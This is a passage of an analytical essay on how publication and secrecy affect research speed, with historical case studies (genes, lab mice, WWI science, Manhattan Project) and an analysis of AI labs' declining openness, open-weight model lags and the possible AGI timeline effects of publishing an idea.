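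The effect of openness also depends on who chooses it. A law or professional norm that made every developer publish would lower the expected profit from everyone's research, so total research spending might fall. Bostrom concludes that such a rule could either speed up or slow down progress. If a single laboratory publishes more than is good for its profits, other companies get free ideas and can still keep their own secret. He thinks this probably speeds up progress, but he assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have spent the lost profit on something unrelated to technology. That assumption is doubtful for today's AI laboratories, which put most of their revenue into computing and research.

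Even one laboratory that gives its work away could reduce total research by crowding out private investment. Suppose a charity spends $10 million on a free translation program. A company had planned to spend $50 million on a better one and earn $60 million, but it now expects to earn only $45 million because customers have a free alternative, so it cancels the project. Total research spending falls by $40 million. In a 2003 model of economic growth by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, free innovation can slow growth in this way under some assumptions. Bostrom notes in the 2016 version of his paper that the model has critics.

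Crowding out is most likely when the free work is a product. A free chatbot takes customers from companies that sell chatbots, whereas a paper on training neural networks makes all their products cheaper to build. For this reason, Bostrom thinks openness is most likely to speed up progress when it concerns theory or methods. He doesn't expect slightly more openness to change the speed of AI development much.

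### Genes under restriction

The race to sequence the human genome produced some of the best evidence on how much restrictions hold back research. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put every gene it sequenced in the public domain. Celera, a private company that started sequencing in 1999, released its draft in 2001 but attached conditions to the genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced. Academics could study these genes for free, but drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. The conditions on each gene lapsed when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

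Drug companies paid Celera for data that everyone knew would soon be free. Craig Venter, who led Celera, explained, "They didn't want to wait for it."

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared the 1,682 Celera genes with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009 an average of 1.2 scientific papers had linked each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

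These gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and nothing in the earlier literature suggested that either group was more promising. Once both groups were free, scientists published about equally often on each. But they still knew less about the genes released later, by an amount consistent with permanently losing one year's research. Across all her tests, Celera's conditions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent.

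Anyone could look up a Celera gene on the company's website, so the loss of later research came from legal restrictions and the trouble of negotiating. Other kinds of restriction may do less damage. In a 2019 paper, Heidi Williams and Bhaven Sampat found no sizeable average effect of gene patents on later research.

The study also leaves open whether Celera slowed genetics overall. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. Many observers attributed the change to the competition. Celera held only 6 percent of human genes. If it entered the race because it hoped for exclusive rights, and the race made the whole genome available up to two years early, the gain could easily outweigh a loss of 20 to 30 percent on those few genes. Williams accepts this possibility, and concludes that a cash reward might have been better for society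 than Celera's exclusive rights if Celera had entered the race either way.

### Freely available mice

DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. One, called Cre-lox, lets researchers remove a gene in chosen tissues, and the other produces "Onco" mice that are prone to cancer. DuPont limited access to the mice and claimed rights over discoveries that scientists made with them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academic researchers free licences and dropped those claims.

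Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, counted citations to the papers that first described 130 of these mice. They compared them with 2,041 papers on other mice, most made with a technique whose patent the University of Utah held but didn't enforce. After the agreements, annual citations to the DuPont mouse papers were 30 percent higher than the comparison predicted. The increase was 22 percent in the early years and 43 percent later, so it wasn't just a rush of postponed work.

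Most of the increase in citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38 percent, while citations by those who had rose by 13 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The new papers also covered a wider range of topics. Murray and colleagues argue that the inventor of a research tool can't foresee all its uses, so restricting it prevents experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

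The agreements don't seem to have discouraged invention either. Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) report in the published version of the paper that scientists created no fewer new engineered mice afterwards. This is some evidence against Schumpeter's worry, but academics make many of these mice and gain a reputation from publishing whether or not anyone pays for a licence. A company that must repay investors could react differently.

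The studies of genes and mice share a weakness. Scientists who take up a newly available mouse may drop other projects to do so, so a 30 percent increase in work on that mouse may not mean 30 percent more research overall. Measuring everything that scientists produce gives a better estimate of the effect on a whole field.

### Science after 1914

The First World War divided Western scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage to science using lists of the world's university scientists and papers from 160 leading journals.

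Citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to research from home. Scientists seem to have stopped citing the new work because they didn't know about it. They were probably not refusing to cite their enemies out of nationalism, because citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall in the same way.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side in the First World War with scientists whose fields had relied on such research from home. American biochemists had depended on foreign work much more than American biologists had. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from leading foreign research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new concepts that later appeared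 in patents.

The war's other disruptions to research don't seem to explain these losses. The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most work on weapons. Scientists who relied on foreign research were also no more likely than others to die in the war.

Most of the damage came from losing access to a small number of papers. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. The drop in papers published was also five to fifteen times as large among the more productive half of scientists as among the rest. Withholding routine results might therefore do a field little harm, while withholding a few important ones from the people best able to use them might do a great deal.

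### Secret patents

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, covering about one application in 25, and cancelled nearly all that remained on 30 November 1945. An invention could therefore stay secret for anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when its order was issued.

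In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and technical class, and checked whether the gap between them changed during the war. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940. The missing citations were mostly from inventions that would have followed within three or four years. Inventors eventually returned to the secret ideas, but those earlier inventions never appeared.

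Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on firms inside the wartime programme, possibly because they could get permission to share secret inventions with others working for the military. If so, secrecy from outsiders hinders research much less when the people most likely to build on an idea are insiders.

Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960. This part of the result probably doesn't apply to a company that chooses secrecy for itself, since it can still sell its product, while firms under a secrecy order often couldn't. Gross searched the catalogues of DuPont, then America's largest chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from secret patents and found almost none in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

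The secrecy orders kept the inventions hidden. New technical words from the secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945.

A more recent study found benefits from a much smaller change in peacetime. Since late 2000, the United States has published most patent applications eighteen months after filing. Before then, it waited until it granted the patent. Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu reported in 2023 that after the change, inventors cited American patents sooner and more often. Nearly identical inventions also became less common, which suggests that inventors were duplicating less of each other's work.

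### Sharing unfinished work

Researchers can also share results before they finish a project. This gives others more to build on but may reduce the sharer's reward. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested this trade-off in a programming contest on the website TopCoder. Boudreau and Lakhani divided 733 people into three groups with similar skills and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School. Each group had its own $6,000 in prizes.

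In one group, everyone could see and reuse each solution as soon as a member submitted it. In another, nobody saw anyone else's work until the contest ended. The third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second.

According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment, more people took part under secrecy, and they worked harder and tried a wider variety of methods. But they put much of that effort into weaker methods. The open group produced better solutions with less effort. Its members tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly until many were close to the best.

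Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early sharing always works better. They tested each set of rules only once, so one brilliant early submission could have improved everyone's results in the open group. They are more confident that early sharing increases reuse but reduces effort and variety.

The loss of variety matters most when the popular approach cannot succeed. If only one of ten possible approaches can succeed and five teams each choose one at random, the chance that at least one team chooses correctly is 41 percent. If four of the teams instead copy the first to report progress, and early progress doesn't indicate which approach will succeed, the chance falls to 10 percent. But if the popular approach works, five teams improving it together will probably finish much sooner than five teams working separately.

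### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. If each split released enough neutrons to cause at least one more, a chain reaction could release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and had assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

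On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and raised the idea of not publishing. In March, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris and physicists at Columbia University, including Szilard and Enrico Fermi, separately found the extra neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to hold them. Joliot-Curie published in *Nature* on 18 March.

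Szilard and his friends tried again at the end of the month to persuade physicists to withhold their results, and won some support in Britain and the United States. Joliot-Curie's team replied by telegram that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew about related work in Washington. They were also competing for credit and could not ensure that everyone else would stay silent. The agreement collapsed without them, and the Columbia papers appeared in April.

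On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction look possible. That week, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to German ministries about the uses of fission, and officials held a first meeting on uranium on 29 April. The physicists might have acted on the earlier papers alone, but continued publication made their case easier to argue.

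### The graphite result

Szilard had more success in keeping results unpublished in 1940. The kind of reactor physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite, which was cheap, and heavy water, which was very scarce. That spring Fermi's measurements showed that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard asked him not to publish. Fermi thought this was absurd, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, took Szilard's side.

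American physicists set up a committee that asked journals to hold back sensitive papers on fission, but it came too late to stop a June 1940 paper in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson announced the discovery of element 93. Their result pointed towards element 94, plutonium, which later fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, mainly from a single plant in Norway that Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, while Fermi produced one with graphite in Chicago in December 1942.

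Secrecy probably slowed the German reactor. If Fermi had published his measurement, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his own graphite sample. But Germany's failure to build a bomb had other causes. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and army officials seem to have decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. In 1942 the army also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

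### What the silence revealed

In 1940, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside neutrons. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and the leading researchers in the field no longer seemed to be publishing. Flerov inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

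Flerov's letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies in Britain had passed on news of the British bomb project in 1941. But he had inferred without any secret documents that fission research had become important, because papers on it had suddenly stopped appearing. The censors had kept the details out of print, but they might have given away less if the same physicists had gone on publishing harmless papers.

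On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of its atomic bomb project. It explained the basic science and named the methods used to produce the bombs' material, but left out the weapon's design and much of the engineering. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to make clear what its scientists could discuss in public. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of a translation.

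A Soviet engineer could learn from Smyth's report which methods had worked, and so which were worth building a factory for. Changes between editions also revealed information. The first printing mentioned that fission products could build up and "poison" a reactor, and the Soviet translators noticed that a later edition left this out.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. The bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium design, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved one or two years. Even with this information, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors, and a shortage of uranium slowed the project.

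### Which findings carry over to AI

AI research depends on computing power much as the bomb projects depended on uranium and factories. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. A biologist who gained access to a Celera gene or a DuPont mouse usually had most of the other equipment already. An AI researcher who reads about a new training method may have no way to try it at full scale, so publication probably speeds up AI research less than it did genetics.

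However, expensive computing also makes duplicated work more wasteful. If five laboratories each spend $100 million finding out that the same method fails, publishing the first failure could have saved the other four $400 million in total. Companies rarely publish failures, and outsiders can't infer them from a finished product, so this waste may be one of the larger drawbacks of secrecy in AI.

We can use the earlier growth rates to estimate how much a loss of shared ideas would delay AGI. Spending, chips and algorithms together double the effective computing power behind the largest models about 2.35 times a year, and algorithms provide one of those doublings. The table shows the delay if AGI would otherwise be ten years away and secrecy slows progress in algorithms but not in spending or chips.

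| Slowdown in algorithmic progress | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.6 months |
| 10 percent | 5 months |
| 30 percent | 18 months |

The last row uses the 30 percent fall in papers that Iaria and colleagues found for American biochemists, which need not mean a 30 percent fall in progress. The figure is probably too high for AI. Journals in 1914 travelled by ship, so a war could stop them, whereas AI researchers post preprints that anyone can read the same day. Researchers also often move between companies and take their knowledge of methods with them. California, where many of the companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A laboratory can therefore delay the spread of an idea but will seldom prevent it for long. Other developers may also find the idea independently, as they probably would have with GPT-3 within about six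 months.

The largest laboratories also resemble the firms in the American wartime programme, in that they employ many of the people best able to build on a new idea, and those people can share it internally. Bostrom reasons that complete secrecy would give large groups a more than proportional advantage, since each group would have to make every discovery itself. Secrecy would then do most harm to universities and small companies. The field would lose discoveries if these groups would otherwise have tried things the large laboratories ignored, as newcomers did with the DuPont mice. Even if all the leading laboratories stopped publishing, a slowdown of 5 to 10 percent in algorithmic progress therefore seems a more reasonable guess than 30 percent.

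The contest on TopCoder suggests that openness could also slow AGI. Most leading developers now build on transformers, the design that Google published in 2017, partly because everyone can see how well it works. If AGI needs a very different design, openness may have drawn researchers away from looking for it. Rapid progress since 2017 makes this hard to believe so far, but transformers could still stop improving before they reach AGI.

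None of the five studies shows how commercial AI laboratories would respond if they had to share everything. If a rule that made them publish sped up progress in algorithms by 10 percent, AGI ten years away would arrive about five months sooner. At the growth rates behind the table, investors would have to halve their spending permanently to cancel that gain, assuming spending still doubled every year from the lower level. A smaller cut would be enough if the cut also slowed the search for better algorithms. A large cut is plausible for laboratories that earn most of their money from selling access to their models, since competitors could copy the methods behind their main product. It is much less likely for companies that also sell chips or cloud computing, because they could earn more if other people's models improved.

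## Have AI companies stopped sharing, and has that slowed anyone down?

AI laboratories don't have to publish their methods, and since 2023 the leading ones have published much less. If rivals relied on those papers to stay close behind, they should have fallen further back by now.

### From open papers to closed reports

In the 2010s AI researchers expected to publish, and companies that wanted to hire them had to let them. Google released its training software, TensorFlow, in 2015 and published the transformer in 2017. Even Apple, which rarely discussed its research, told its AI staff in December 2016 that they could write papers. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described the model's design.

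OpenAI broke with its earlier openness when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report was nearly a hundred pages long but left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and said of the company's past openness, "we were wrong".

Google became more guarded at about the same time. According to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean told researchers in February 2023 that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Google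 DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but the wartime evidence suggests that most of the slowdown from secrecy comes from withholding a few important results. Cottier thought rivals would have needed about six months to rediscover GPT-3's results, so they may already have worked out most of what is in an embargoed paper by the time it comes out.

Meta has changed direction on open weights more than once. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that within a year Meta's leaders were reportedly discussing whether to drop the open-weight model they were building in favour of a closed one. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Meta seems to have partly reversed course since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted in September that a major American laboratory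 had just returned to open weights, and Lambert (2026) listed Muse among the open-weight families in an October lecture, *Open Language Models*.

Open weights also leave a lot out. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a wider measure by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score roughly halved. The 2025 edition used partly different questions, which may explain some of the fall. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, two of the things a rival would most like to know.

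Some new laboratories have been secretive from the start. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and within a year investors had valued it at $32 billion, although it had released no product and described no method. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes similar secrecy at AMI Labs, which is building world models that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Its founder, Yann LeCun, had credited DeepSeek's success to open research the year before. These companies can recruit researchers despite this secrecy because they offer large sums and famous colleagues.

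### What outside evaluators may publish

By autumn 2026 the companies were also trying to control what outside evaluators published about them. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab and might carry its secrets to a competitor. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

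Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that the companies insisted on strict control over publication until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed three days later. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but does not approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

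These compromises are hard to apply because the same fact can matter for safety and for competition. An evaluator who wants to know how soon AI will automate AI research needs to see how much Anthropic's models help the company's researchers. A competitor who saw the same numbers would learn which research tasks to automate first.

### METR's redacted assessment

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided figures on training and computing, scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

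METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also reported no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it to check.

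In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders have to take this disagreement partly on trust too, because METR had read a private version of the risk report.

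Anthropic evidently believes that shared information speeds up other developers, since it gave that as its reason for the cuts. This doesn't show that Anthropic fears an earlier AGI. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and anything that helped OpenAI catch up would have made those shares worth less, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have made the same cuts.

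What Anthropic revealed is more informative. It let METR publish the finding that AI was roughly doubling its pace, which AP (2026) reported the same day. Four days later it released a new flagship model, and later that month it announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If showing that something works helps leading rivals more than publishing the method does, as seems to have happened with GPT-3 and o1, a company trying mainly to delay AGI would have kept these results secret too. Anthropic hid its methods and advertised what they could do, as a company with a commercial motive would. But a purely commercial company would have had little reason to give METR access.

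### How methods still spread

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired many of OpenAI's leading researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. Meta's previous models had been well behind the best, but in April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored about as well on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index as the leading models of two months earlier. Meta also spent enormous sums on chips, so the new researchers were not the only reason for the improvement.

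Competitors can study a product by using it. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent ordinary queries to two of OpenAI's older models and, for less than $20, worked out the exact numbers in each model's final layer, up to some mathematical symmetries. The final layer is only a small part of a model, and OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder. More often, rivals see what a product can do and work out their own way of doing it. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public.

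A company can also train its model on the answers a rival's product gives. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, about 25 times what researchers have needed to pass on R1's reasoning skills to another model. Such copying works best for narrow skills. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 84 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97 percent, but 34 percent on a set of difficult science questions where R1 scored 72 percent. Epoch AI guesses that copying lets a company match a rival's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

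Open-weight releases let other developers reuse whole designs. Moonshot based its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 closely on the design DeepSeek had published with V3 seven months earlier, so it could spend its effort on other improvements. Such releases can also change competitors' policies. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and named DeepSeek as a reason.

Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because a successful thief leaves no public record. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. No public evidence shows that the files helped anyone build a better model. To use them fully, a company would have needed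 to design and manufacture chips, which takes years.

Keeping methods secret doesn't completely close any of these channels. A company could prevent most of the copying by refusing to sell its best model, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

### How far behind are the followers?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests. The lag is the time from that day to the release of the open model's weights.

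| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

If secrecy had been holding followers back, recent lags should be longer than early ones. Amazon's recent lag is longer, but Moonshot's latest is the shortest in the table. The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Anthropic's newest model had extended the lead.

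Epoch AI's averages show at most a small increase in the lag of open-weight models, from three months in October 2025 to four the following May. The timing of a few releases could easily account for that difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the same company as Raschka's, found that the lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 and released less than a month later, was only 130 days behind in Raschka's analysis.

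Other comparisons give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives the average since 2023. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But a follower can catch up on general tests while remaining well behind on particular skills, and Amodei's estimate has held up reasonably well. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag near the bottom of that range.

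*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that the gap between open and closed models is closing. It divides the history of language models into three periods and measures how long open models took to match an early closed leader in each. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after about seventeen months, an updated R1 matched the first o1 after eight and a half months, and a Moonshot model passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in less than five. However, the first closed model of each period is the easiest to catch. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

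Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 also suggests that secrecy doesn't slow competitors much. OpenAI published most of GPT-3's recipe, yet Meta took 23 months to release an equivalent. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and Meta released a rough match, Llama 3.1, after 16 months. By then many more companies wanted such a model and could pay for one, which seems to have mattered more than the missing details.

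But the lags may hide a growing difference in ability. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a model three months behind could handle tasks about three-quarters as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the figure falls to 56 percent. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic keeps its best model private for longer than it used to, the public comparison will understate its lead.

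These figures suggest that publishing less, while still selling models to the public, has not visibly widened the gap between leading companies and their followers. No company has tried real isolation, so the figures can't show how far followers would fall behind if nothing leaked.

### How much techniques depend on scale

A published technique may also help a follower much less than the leader, because some techniques are useful only with a great deal of computing power. In a 2025 paper on the origin of algorithmic progress, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main inventions of those years on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. From published research, they estimated that other inventions added less than another tenfold, for a total gain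 below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older networks that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had designed, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. By extrapolating to the size of the leading models, they accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers. Their experiments were far smaller than those models, so that figure is less certain than the finding that the advantage grows with scale.

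If a technique's benefit doubles with every hundredfold increase in computing power, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get about 30 percent less benefit from it. Publishing the technique would help both laboratories but leave the follower further behind. A tenfold difference is realistic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, by the count in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

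In 2026, Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT examined whether the leading companies have a "secret sauce", meaning techniques that their competitors lack. They analysed 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. Secret and shared techniques mattered more for smaller models, where a good method let a company reach a given score with much less compute. Closed companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so the researchers relied on estimates for many of the most important models.

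Reasoning models are an exception. Training a model to reason improved it more than most other inventions had, for a modest amount of extra computing, and rivals copied the idea within months. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT quoted in Fast Company Middle East, thinks the leaders' advantage is shrinking because so much improvement now comes from this kind of later training. If he is right, a leaked technique helps a follower more today than it did in 2020. But computing power still limits how many techniques a follower can test. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of it for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what works.

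### Catching up and moving the lead

Most of this evidence is about followers, and helping them catch up changes the date of AGI only if one of them builds it first or speeds up the leader. For example, if a follower published an idea that saved the leader a month, AGI would arrive a month sooner.

Followers can also push the leader to work faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with 120 and 213 days in the two periods before. They were probably reacting to each other more than to open-weight models. But followers can slow the leader down by taking its customers, which leaves it less money for research. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to fifty times less. According to Interconnects, a newsletter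 on open models, this effect is limited because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people still pay for those.

The leading companies may have lost something when they stopped sharing with each other, but they can now use everyone else's research without sharing their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, publish detailed papers that OpenAI and Anthropic can read and use. Epoch AI notes that big laboratories still follow the academic literature for this reason. Outsiders can't tell how much of this research the leaders use, because the leaders no longer describe their methods.

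A simple calculation suggests that secrecy between AI companies slows them only slightly as long as ideas leak. If three equal companies each produce a third of all new algorithms and learn the others' ideas six months late, each is half a year behind on two-thirds of its algorithms. If algorithms double effective computing power once a year, as in the earlier estimates, each company loses a third of a doubling. Chips, spending and algorithms together provide 2.35 doublings a year, so the companies would make up the loss in about seven weeks. The loss doesn't grow with time unless researchers need their rivals' latest ideas to develop their own next ones, in which case progress itself slows down. A 10 percent slowdown in algorithmic progress would delay AGI by five months if AGI were ten years away, as estimated earlier, but by less than two months if it were three years away.

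Nobody could see a loss of that size in the record. Progress sped up after the leading companies stopped publishing, but their spending also rose sharply and AI began to do part of the research. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone has too wide a range to show a 10 percent slowdown in one ingredient.

AI's growing role in research may change how much secrecy matters. A leading company can run many more copies of its best model than a trailing one can, and it can start using a model months before releasing it to customers. Epoch AI expects this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stays the same. A competitor that learned exactly how Anthropic automates its research would still need a model as good as Anthropic's and enough chips to run it.

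## When should an idea be held back?

Secrecy usually only delays the spread of an idea, so a researcher deciding whether to publish must weigh how much sooner publication would bring AGI against what others would lose by waiting for the idea. Anyone who wants AGI as soon as possible has little reason to hesitate. The choice is harder for people who think the world needs more time to prepare, especially if their own research is part of the preparation.

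### How many days a paper might cost

A rough estimate needs three figures:

acceleration = rediscovery delay × chance of use × share of progress

The chance of use is the probability that a developer who could change when AGI arrives adopts the idea before discovering it independently. The share of progress is the fraction of the field's progress on its current bottleneck that depends on the idea. If the share is 20 percent, developers without the idea progress 20 percent more slowly until someone rediscovers it.

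Suppose the rediscovery delay is six months, the chance of use is 50 percent and the share is 20 percent. Publication then brings AGI forward by 6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. These figures are illustrative, although six months is Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Figure changed | Low value | AGI sooner by | High value | AGI sooner by |
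|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery delay | 1 month | 3 days | 18 months | 55 days |
| Chance of use | 10% | 4 days | 90% | 33 days |
| Share of progress | 0.1% | 2 hours | 50% | 46 days |

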